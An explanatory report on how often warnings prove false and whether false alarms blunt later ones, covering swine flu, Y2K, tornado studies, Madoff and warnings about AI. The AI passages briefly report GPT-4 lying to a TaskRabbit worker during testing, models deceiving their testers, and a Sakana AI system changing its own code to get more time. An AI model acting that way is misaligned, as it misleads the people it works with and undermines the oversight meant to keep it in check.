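| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

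The United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism did not appear to matter in people. In 1968 the FDA withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The agency was slow to approve other uses of irradiation, which kills germs, and a 1981 World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture planned for extra maize planting because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, to destroy much of the harvest. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed. The fourth case was the swine flu programme of 1976.

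### Why the two counts differ

Mazur asked whether a warning was true, whatever the government did about it. Hansen and Tickner left out scares that no regulator acted on. For example, in 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no such link, but many British parents had already refused the vaccine. Health agencies never stopped recommending it, so the scare does not count as a regulatory false positive.

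The same rule excludes Bendectin, the American name for Debendox, the morning-sickness drug that William McBride wrongly blamed for birth defects. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits, not a ban, but pregnant women still lost a useful medicine.

How each study treats unsettled cases makes an even bigger difference. Mazur put every warning into one of two groups, while Hansen and Tickner left 32 undecided. In Anderson's account of Mazur's work, the 1959 cranberry scare is a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner consider the evidence unsettled.

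Most of the gap disappears if the 88 cases are counted more as Mazur would have counted them. Leaving out the unsettled and mixed cases, and treating all eleven unregulated scares as false, gives 15 false alarms out of 43, or 35 per cent. That count is probably too high, because some of the unregulated scares were about real harm, such as the one over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

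Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to measure how often precaution goes wrong but rejected the researchers' method. He argued that they had called many uncertain risks "real" without showing that anyone had been harmed. For example, they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proof of a cause, and had counted dioxin as a real risk on the assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil. He wrote that such methods could make a nonexistent danger look real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

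Hansen and his co-authors replied in the same issue of the journal. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner conceded that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently, and that deciding whether a risk is acceptable is partly a policy judgement, but they stood by their finding that genuine false positives were rare. They published their verdict on every case so that others could repeat the work.

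Cox's objection is serious because Hansen and Tickner applied unequal standards. They called a risk real if there was a hazard and people or wildlife were exposed to it, but called it false only if there was high confidence that it did no harm, which is much harder to establish. They themselves reported that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for substances that probably do not cause cancer.

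Mazur measured how often prominent American health warnings were right in one period, and Hansen and Tickner measured how often complaints of over-regulation were justified. Neither count gives the base rate, which is the share of all suspected dangers that turn out to be real. To estimate that, researchers would have to list suspected dangers before the evidence came in, including those that never reached the newspapers, and follow every one.

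Hansen and Tickner also concluded that false positives are "few and far between" compared with misses, but their study can't show that because they didn't search for misses in the same way. The agency's other case studies were mostly misses, but its editors hadn't chosen them at random either. When the editors prepared their first volume, published in 2001, they asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones, which is some evidence that clear examples are hard to find. But regulators who demand strong proof before acting will produce few false positives no matter how unreliable the warnings are, and Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators have tended to demand such proof.

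### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began getting respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight march and died. On 12 February, the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in samples from him and three others. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study published by the federal health department, reports that investigators eventually confirmed 13 cases of illness and estimated from blood tests that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. Other accounts put the number nearer 200.

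The CDC had good reasons to worry. The virus had spread from person to person, and it resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies against it. Experts also believed that a major change in the flu virus always led to a pandemic, and that pandemics occurred roughly every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968.

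But the outbreak had stopped. An ordinary strain of flu soon dominated at Fort Dix, and investigators found no spread of swine flu between people in the surrounding towns, at other army camps or abroad. The theory of regular cycles was based on very few pandemics.

The CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March. Most members later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not argue about these figures at the meeting. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, raised the idea of making a vaccine and storing it until there was more evidence of spread, but the committee never properly debated it.

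The committee had little time because manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the supply for the following winter and usually slaughtered their roosters at that point. Without the roosters, they could not start again for months. David Sencer, the CDC's director, therefore recommended producing enough vaccine for the whole population and preparing to vaccinate everyone. On 24 March President Gerald Ford met leading experts, who unanimously supported the plan. He announced it alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the creators of the two polio vaccines, and Congress approved $135 million.

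Later studies of people and monkeys suggested that the virus was mild. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all of them minor. The programme's scientists knew of the British results, but the plan went ahead.

Manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them from lawsuits over side effects. Congress agreed in August, after an unexplained pneumonia among veterans in Philadelphia revived fears of flu. The illness turned out to be Legionnaires' disease, which is unrelated to flu. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the manufacturers' demand made people suspect there was something wrong with the vaccine.

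Vaccination began in October, and health workers reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. By mid-December the CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and six of the patients had died. The disorder was several times more common among vaccinated people than among others, and officials suspended the programme on 16 December. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean about 450 extra cases. No swine flu epidemic occurred anywhere that winter.

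Federal, state and local agencies had spent about $124 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and Hansen and Tickner estimate that compensation and legal costs added roughly $100 million. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

The warning was false, but acting on it may still have been reasonable. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the American economy about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the programme could have prevented all of such a loss, its final bill of about $224 million would have been justified at any probability of a pandemic above 3 to 6 per cent, ignoring inflation. If it could have prevented half, the threshold would have been about 6 to 12 per cent. The advisers' private estimates of the probability ranged from below these thresholds to well above them, so the decision depended on estimates that nobody discussed.

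In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to inject people. Manufacturing had a tight deadline because of the eggs, but the injections could have waited. They suggest a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. They also wanted the advisers to say what evidence would make them change course, which was Alexander's underlying question. No second outbreak came, so under such a plan the government would have paid for the vaccine and harmed almost nobody.

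Waiting would have been riskier if the danger had been real. In 1957 officials had distributed only about a quarter of the vaccine before large outbreaks began, and Sencer feared that flu would again spread faster than they could respond. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of another outbreak. That is a long time in an epidemic, but a stockpile would have saved the months needed to make the vaccine.

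Sencer never accepted that the government had been wrong to act. Thirty years later, he and Donald Millar, who had helped to run the programme, wrote that overreacting was better than underreacting when lives were at stake. But they conceded that the decision to start vaccination based on the Fort Dix outbreak alone was seriously questionable, and that Ford's personal involvement had made the programme harder to change or stop.

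### The year 2000 problem

The swine flu epidemic would not have come even if nobody had been vaccinated, so that warning was wrong. A warning is harder to judge when people spend years removing the danger. The best-known example is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would read "00" as 1900. In the 1990s engineers warned that payrolls, banks, power stations and hospitals could fail when the date changed. Some commentators predicted that planes would crash and society would break down.

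By common estimates, companies and governments worldwide spent about $300 billion checking and replacing software, roughly a third of it in the United States. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had invented or exaggerated the threat.

The fault was real, and some systems that engineers had missed did fail. In the last days of December 1999, about 10,000 British card terminals stopped accepting payments because they could not process dates in the new year. At midnight on December 31, a ground station that handled images from American spy satellites broke down for several hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of the chance that their babies had Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until May. Engineers had found and corrected many similar faults before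 the deadline, so the Y2K warning was at least partly self-defeating.

The best evidence against the heavy spending comes from places that did much less. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late or spent relatively little, and many small businesses in the United States did almost nothing, yet none of them suffered widespread breakdowns. The Australian economist John Quiggin argues from such comparisons that much of the money went on unnecessary work, and that most organisations could have fixed minor faults as they appeared.

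The comparison resembles the one between countries that sold thalidomide and countries that did not, but is less reliable. Russia depended less on computers than the United States did. Countries that started late could copy what others had learned and received corrected software from the same international suppliers. A small shop could also wait for its till to fail and then replace it, but a bank could not do that with its accounts. The light damage in these countries is good evidence against predictions of general collapse, but it does not show that banks, airlines and power companies could safely have ignored the problem.

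The Y2K warning was also easier to check in advance than most warnings about technology. It had a fixed date and a known remedy, and engineers could test a system by setting its clock forward. By late 1999 many governments had enough test results to expect only minor trouble, though some of the public still feared a disaster.

### The Population Bomb

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* (1968) with the claim that "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Defenders of a failed forecast can say that it prompted people to prevent the harm, but Ehrlich had ruled out that defence in advance.

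Famines in the 1970s, including those in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, killed a few million people, a small fraction of the number Ehrlich had forecast. The world's population has since more than doubled, and the average amount of food per person has risen. Ehrlich had also doubted that India would ever feed itself, yet Indian farmers more than doubled their wheat harvest between 1965 and 1972 by planting new high-yield varieties. Plant breeders had developed these varieties before his book appeared, so the larger harvests cannot be credited to his warning.

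Ehrlich later pointed to the many millions who had died from hunger and related diseases since 1968, and to the damage a growing population was doing to the environment. Both are serious problems, but neither makes his forecast of mass famine within a decade correct. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years. Adjusted for inflation, all five prices fell, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576.

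The book was a weak warning from the start by Mazur's test of sources. Ehrlich was a respected scientist, but he specialised in butterflies rather than farming, and he published the book with the Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group. The fear he expressed was already widespread and had serious consequences. India's government sterilised about eight million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure. The book did not cause this, since India's family planning programme dated from 1952, but alarm about population had made coercion easier to defend.

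### Have AI safety advocates already cried wolf?

Early fears about trains and electricity were of local harm. Victorian doctors worried that railway travel could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared electric wires after several fatal accidents, but no serious body of experts expected either technology to cause human extinction. Sceptics of AI warnings often cite past panics about technology, and at a conference in December 2024 the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

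The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a closer comparison. In 2008 opponents sued in Hawaii to stop it, claiming that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists reviewed the claim and overwhelmingly rejected it. Experts have reached no such agreement about advanced AI, and prominent researchers are among those giving the warning. Their expertise is a reason to take it seriously, though Ehrlich's example shows that a distinguished scientist can be badly wrong about the future.

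At the same conference, the journalist Kevin Roose made the more specific charge that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing AI systems that did not end the world. Whether the charge is fair depends on what the advocates had predicted.

The oldest example that critics cite is GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing English. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others. Newspapers reported that the company thought its program too dangerous to release, and people retelling the story later sometimes said that OpenAI had feared for humanity's survival, which it had not claimed. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

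OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The warning looks like a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, though it did little harm beyond delaying a research model by nine months. It was more accurate about where the technology was heading, since people have used later models for spam and impersonation. But the political damage has been smaller than many expected. Meta reported that AI-generated material made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections in 2024.

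Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let outsiders test whether the model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The testers, whose group later became METR, found it ineffective at this, though they had not examined the final version. In one test that became famous, the model told a TaskRabbit worker that it had poor eyesight so that he would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Many retellings left out that a researcher had set the task and carried out the model's instructions. The episode was evidence that the model could deceive someone, but the testers had not warned that GPT-4 was about to escape.

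Eight days after GPT-4 was released, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. They warned of propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might one day replace humans, and asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. They did not predict that GPT-4 would cause a catastrophe or give a date for one.

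Two other warnings that spring were similar in this respect. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. None of the three documents claimed that existing models put people in immediate danger, though some critics have since described them that way.

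The critics still have a point about the pause letter. Asking for an immediate halt implies that continuing is unsafe, yet developers went on to train and release many systems stronger than GPT-4 without the loss of control that the signatories feared. Anyone who expected the next generation of models to be catastrophic was wrong. But someone can reasonably want a precaution against a danger they consider unlikely, as most of the CDC's advisers did in 1976.

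Some warnings and proposals from the same movement have held up less well. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky argued that advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and would lead to human extinction by default. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict controls for a class of potentially dangerous AI models, starting with those trained using 10²³ computing operations. Meta had already released a model above that level for anyone to download, and it caused no catastrophe. The proposal was a rule, not a forecast, but such a low threshold makes it easier to accuse the whole movement of exaggeration.

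The main warning, of a future AI that escapes human control, fits Hansen and Tickner's "jury is still out" better than true or false. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a failure until 2043. Yudkowsky has generally declined to give dates for AI, which may be honest caution but leaves critics with no date by which they could show he was wrong.

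The years since 2023 without an AI catastrophe are some evidence against the warnings. Suppose one person had put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent a year and another had put it at practically zero. The first would have given a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of getting through three years safely, and the second would have been nearly certain of it. Three years without a catastrophe should therefore reduce the odds that the first person is right by about a quarter. Anyone who had been certain of a catastrophe within those three years would have been wrong.

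## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

When Roulston and Smith put the cry-wolf effect into a formula, they had to guess how quickly people stop responding. Other researchers have since looked for the effect in tornado records, surveys and experiments. Findings from the field studies conflict on whether it exists, and the experiments suggest a small effect.

Shlomo Breznitz of the University of Haifa brought the idea into psychology with experiments in which he threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled them. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) treated credibility as necessary for a warning system to work. He found that every false alarm reduced it, according to the magazine Nautilus. People who trust the system less take less care when the next alarm comes. But his volunteers learned for certain that the threat was over, whereas people outside a laboratory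 often never find out why a danger did not appear.

### Three studies of tornado warnings

Most American tornado warnings are false, so if false alarms strongly discourage people from heeding later warnings, the effect should be visible in tornado casualties. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. They also calculated that the weather service could not reduce casualties by detecting more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

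Casualty counts do not show whether anyone ignored a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of 17 weather events, most of them real tornadoes. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher cut the odds of sheltering, rather than doing nothing, by about 39 per cent.

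Yet the people interviewed had little idea how often the warnings were false. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. Their ratings did not predict whether they had taken shelter.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and also found that residents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were. But in this survey, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Perhaps people who worry about tornadoes pay more attention to warnings, and so notice more of the false ones.

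The three results can all be true if people respond to false alarms without counting them. People often check what their neighbours are doing before they act on an alarm. If a few households in a county stop taking shelter after several false alarms, others may copy them without knowing the false alarm ratio. Lim and colleagues also studied a single region, and if the ratio varied less there than across the whole country, its effect would have been harder to detect.

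False alarms may also have had no effect, and the counties may have differed in some other way. Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people, but everyone in a county shared the same false-alarm ratio, so the study was in effect comparing 17 places. Only 11 per cent of the households they tried to interview took part, and the researchers urged caution about the result. Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods had mostly found no cry-wolf effect, and most people who evacuate unnecessarily for one hurricane say they would leave again for another. To separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of where people live, researchers have to assign the false alarms themselves.

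### The road-salting experiment

In LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, students played the manager of a company that keeps roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spend $1,000 of imaginary money to salt the roads. If they did not salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 per cent.

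Most participants also got advice from a computer, and LeClerc varied how likely freezing had to be before it recommended salt. The table gives the results for the 354 students he analysed, leaving out a comparison group that got no advice. A compliance score of 1 means that people's decisions matched the advice no more often than they would have without it.

| Threshold for advising salt | Alarms | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
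|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) found in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* that people followed the advice less and made worse decisions at the 10 per cent threshold than at 20 per cent. This was the first controlled evidence they knew of for a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. They described the effect as moderate and false alarms as "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015).

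Reducing false alarms further by raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent, the kind of change Roulston and Smith had proposed, made no significant difference to people who saw only the advice. At 40 per cent, trust was highest, but people no longer followed the advice more often than would be expected by chance, possibly because it had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Trust and compliance can therefore move in opposite directions, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that measure only trust.

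Stating the probability of freezing worked better. At the 20 per cent threshold, adding the probability to the advice cut the expected cost of people's decisions from about $1,050 to $991 a night. The best possible strategy would have cost $920, so adding the probability closed almost half of the gap. Compliance rose from 1.11 to 1.20. LeClerc suggests that people like to apply their own tolerance for risk, and that a forecast that gives a probability looks less wrong when the event does not happen.

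The experiment tested only advice that was wrong between more than half and about two-thirds of the time, so it cannot show how people treat an alarm that is wrong once in ten times or 99 times in a hundred. The participants were also psychology students playing a computer game about a frozen road for a few dollars, with no real danger to fear.

### How long the damage lasts

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes a larger experiment, run online with 2,000 people in Britain. Participants started each of ten imaginary seasons with 500 points, which they would lose if the climate turned extreme. After seeing a forecast, they said how much they would pay for full protection. One group got accurate forecasts, another too many warnings and a third too few. In the tenth season everyone got an accurate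 forecast, so the researchers could compare how the groups responded.

| Average payment offered in season 10 | After a warning | After no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecasts before | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms before | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many missed alarms before | 349 points | 202 points |

In the group with many false alarms, about 58 per cent of earlier warnings had been false, compared with 25 per cent in the accurate group, but this lowered the response to a new warning by only 8 per cent. People in the false-alarm group still offered more when the forecast gave a higher probability of an extreme season, and their offers were as sensitive to that probability as those of the accurate group. This suggests that people can distrust a warning and still use the probability given with it. Because every group saw probabilities, the experiment did not test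 whether including them helps.

The effect persisted, however. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final offer about as much as those in seasons seven to nine. In an earlier version of the road-salting task, LeClerc found that people who first received poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. Both experiments took place in a single sitting, which lasted about ten minutes for the British participants, so neither shows that distrust lasts for years.

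Missed alarms had the opposite effect and made people more careful, whether or not they received a warning. If a forecaster stays silent to protect her credibility, people may therefore be better prepared for the next danger, but only after suffering one without warning.

### One false alarm or eight

On 26 October 2024 the Israeli military blew up an underground Hezbollah facility in southern Lebanon. The blast shook the ground like a magnitude 3.6 earthquake, but within four seconds Israel's automatic warning system estimated its magnitude at 5.2, above its alert threshold of 4.5, according to the conference poster *early-warning alert in Israel due to a 370 T explosion* (2025). More than a million people received an earthquake alert, the first the system had sent to the public.

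*Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) reports a survey of 1,043 people, both recipients and non-recipients of the alert, conducted soon afterwards. Most were still willing to follow earthquake alerts and tolerated false ones, though less than they tolerated false missile alerts. Israelis had by then lived through a year of almost daily missile alerts, so they had recent proof that those warnings could be real. The survey measured what people said they would do, and no second earthquake alert tested whether they would do it.

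Repeated false alarms can do more damage. In July 2020 a siren went off in Carnation, a small town in Washington State, with a warning that the dam upstream had failed. Residents fled, and traffic blocked the roads before people learned that workers had set the siren off by accident. Seven more false alarms followed in less than four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew this was probably the wrong decision. But the director of a centre for older people said the false alarms had left it better prepared.

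Carnation is only one town, and its sirens were wrong every time, whereas none of the experiments used warnings that were always wrong. Still, it shows that people can ignore a warning system that has never been right, even if additional false alarms have a small effect on average.

### Explanations, probabilities and near misses

PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing from a research centre at University College London, advises agencies to explain every false alarm, because people who understand why one happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, draw the same conclusion from past research. They wrote it after hundreds of people in Wellington, New Zealand, evacuated in June 2026 because of huge waves that did little damage. They want authorities to publish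 a review after each such event, as California requires, so that people can tell a sensible precaution from an overreaction.

The timing and content of an explanation seem to matter. LeClerc told some participants beforehand how the computer produced its advice and that following it would benefit them in the long run, and they still ignored the advice. That is different from explaining afterwards why a particular alarm was wrong. People also have to believe the explanation. In January 2018 officials in Hawaii mistakenly announced an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction to everyone's phones. UCI News reports that anxiety on Twitter continued after officials posted corrections there, and that some people did not know whether to trust them.

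Stating warnings as probabilities helps partly because a warning is then not necessarily wrong when no disaster follows. The paper *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* notes that people stop complying fastest when they take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire services do with daily danger ratings.

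A near miss, such as a storm that weakens just before it reaches a town, is also different from a groundless alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that did not develop. Another 35 per cent described a warning without good cause, and a few of them said the forecasters had lied. The public evidently distinguishes between these two kinds of error, although official scores put them in one category. But people's definitions did not predict whether they had taken shelter, so there is little evidence yet that separating near misses from groundless alarms would change behaviour.

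### Why technology warnings are different

Participants in the road-salting experiment received advice 60 times, and each time they learned the next morning whether it had been right. People who hear warnings about technology seldom get such quick and repeated feedback. The main warning about AI has not yet been proved right or wrong, so strictly speaking it can't yet have caused a cry-wolf effect.

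Even a correct warning may lose its force. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes how a warning can work at first and then fade as people have one safe experience after another. Factory workers who are told every day that noise damages their ears, but notice no harm that day, may stop wearing protection. Someone who uses a chatbot daily without trouble is in a similar position. Those safe experiences are weak evidence about the danger that future systems might pose, but they are more vivid than a verbal warning.

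The experiments also used only one source of advice, whereas the public hears about technology from many. In the United States, different authorities send phone alerts about storms and missing people. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, told Nautilus that someone annoyed by missing-person alerts may switch off alerts and miss one for a tornado. If people also lump together warnings about the same technology, a campaigner's careless claim could make them less likely to believe a careful scientist, though none of these experiments tested this.

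When many people can raise an alarm, early false alarms are also very likely. Suppose a hundred people are watching a technology and each has a 2 per cent chance of raising an alarm too soon in a given year. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one does so that year is 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A weather service can discipline its forecasters and publish a review when they are wrong, but nobody has that authority over everyone who might sign an open letter or talk to a newspaper.

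When a subject is politically contested, people may also distrust a warning for reasons unrelated to the warner's record. In April 2026 a New Zealand mayor refused to join his neighbours in declaring an emergency over a cyclone and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves and colleagues think distrust of institutions is the underlying problem in such cases. If so, a better record of accuracy would not be enough to regain those people's trust.

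### The Lemoine effect

In *The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that early alarms do lasting harm. They say every alarm about AI is "first raised too early, by the most easily alarmed person", and others correctly dismiss it because the technology is still harmless. They think that when the technology becomes dangerous, the subject is hard to raise again because people have learned to regard it as foolish.

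Yudkowsky and Soares named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. They also list incidents that people once said would count as warning signs. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived their testers, and a system from Sakana AI tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that none of these systems was dangerous, but they complain that researchers got used to such behaviour while it was harmless.

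The first step of the argument is plausible. The person with the lowest threshold for alarm will usually speak first, and that threshold is likely to be lower when more people are watching. But "every" is too strong for technology in general, because the first warnings linking thalidomide to birth defects came too late rather than too early.

The experiments give less support to the claim that a dismissed alarm is hard to raise again. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that false alarms had a persistent effect, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but it was a reduction of 8 per cent, and people still responded to stronger evidence. What happened in Carnation is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but it took several false alarms from the same siren. But nobody in the experiments faced ridicule for heeding a warning. An engineer who has seen what happened to Lemoine may keep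 quiet to protect her career even if she takes the evidence seriously.

Their own example, machine consciousness, is mixed evidence. They quote instructions from Anthropic and OpenAI that stop chatbots from confidently claiming to be conscious, and they see this as silencing the alarm without investigating it. But the same instructions tell the chatbots to treat the question as open or debated. So the companies did not dismiss it as absurd, even though Lemoine had raised it first and been ridiculed.

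Deception is a better test, because the evidence has grown stronger since the early incidents. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests in which the model was reportedly more deceptive, which it probably would not have done if those incidents had taught developers to ignore such warnings. But OpenAI's managers had detailed results from their own staff, and the public may react differently if it only hears another story about a lying chatbot.

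Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reason to worry about even a small loss of attention. In the experiments the danger did not grow over time, so past false alarms were a fair guide to future ones. But if AI systems become more capable every year, people who learn from experience with weak, harmless systems will be too relaxed about strong ones. They conclude that governments should act on ordinary warnings now and not wait for an unmistakable disaster, which may never come or may come too late.

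People who give warnings can also reduce the problem by saying exactly what they are warning about. A researcher who catches a weak model deceiving its testers can say that this model is harmless, name the abilities that would make the same behaviour dangerous, and estimate how likely it is that some model will have them within a few years. Her warning is then not a false alarm if the weak model does no harm.

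## Why some warnings are believed and others dismissed

An exact warning is harder to dismiss later as a false alarm, but officials may still not act on it. Harry Markopolos, a money manager in Boston, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, who was running a huge fraud and how to confirm it. He first contacted the SEC in 2000, but the fraud continued until it collapsed in December 2008.

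### The warnings about Madoff

Bernard Madoff was a prominent New York stockbroker who also managed other people's money. Markopolos's employer wanted to offer a competing product, so Markopolos tried to work out how Madoff earned his returns. The returns were steady whether the stock market rose or fell, with hardly a losing month. Madoff said he protected his clients' shares with options, which are contracts that can pay out when prices fall. Markopolos calculated that protecting so much money would have required more options than existed in the market.

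Harry Markopolos told a House subcommittee in February 2009 that Madoff's fraud involved less than $7 billion when he first went to the SEC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmaker says SEC hindering House's Madoff probe*. By the time of the hearing, estimates of investors' potential losses had reached $50 billion. In 2005 Markopolos sent the agency a report called "The World's Largest Hedge Fund Is a Fraud", which listed 29 red flags, as The Washington Times (2009) reported. He thought Madoff was probably running a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays earlier investors with money from later ones.

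The SEC examined Madoff's firm three times and investigated it twice, but never thoroughly and competently, according to its inspector general, whose findings Corporate Law and Governance (2009) quotes. He found no evidence that improper connections with the Madoff family had influenced the staff. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the clearing house that records who owns which shares, and he later said he had expected this to expose him. Nobody used the number to check whether the shares existed. Investigators eventually found that the firm had made none of the trades it claimed for perhaps 13 years, according to the ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says*.

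Markopolos blamed incompetence and an unwillingness to challenge someone so important. But he was also an awkward messenger. ABC News' *Madoff Whistleblower Slams SEC* (2009) describes him as a former rival of Madoff's, so SEC staff could suspect him of trying to damage a competitor. He could also be abrasive. He told Congress that the SEC's entire staff, if seated in Boston's baseball stadium, would not be able to find first base.

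### The Cassandra coefficient

Markopolos is one of the main examples in *Warnings* (2017), a book by Richard Clarke, the former counter-terrorism adviser, and R. P. Eddy, who also served on the National Security Council. They call people like him Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth who was cursed never to be believed. In The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke writes that such people and their warnings share features that should make it possible to tell them in advance from a "Chicken Little" who spreads baseless fear.

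Clarke and Eddy's Cassandra coefficient consists of 24 features in four groups, and the user judges how strongly each group applies. Garber (2017), reviewing their book in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, notes that they present the coefficient as an aid to judgement, not a formula.

In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, a blogger who picks investments for a living applied the list to the Madoff case. The last column of the table gives the blogger's scores.

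| Group | Some of the features | In the Madoff case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning | Nothing like it has happened before; it sounds outlandish; a response is available | Ponzi schemes were familiar, and the SEC could have checked his account | Low |
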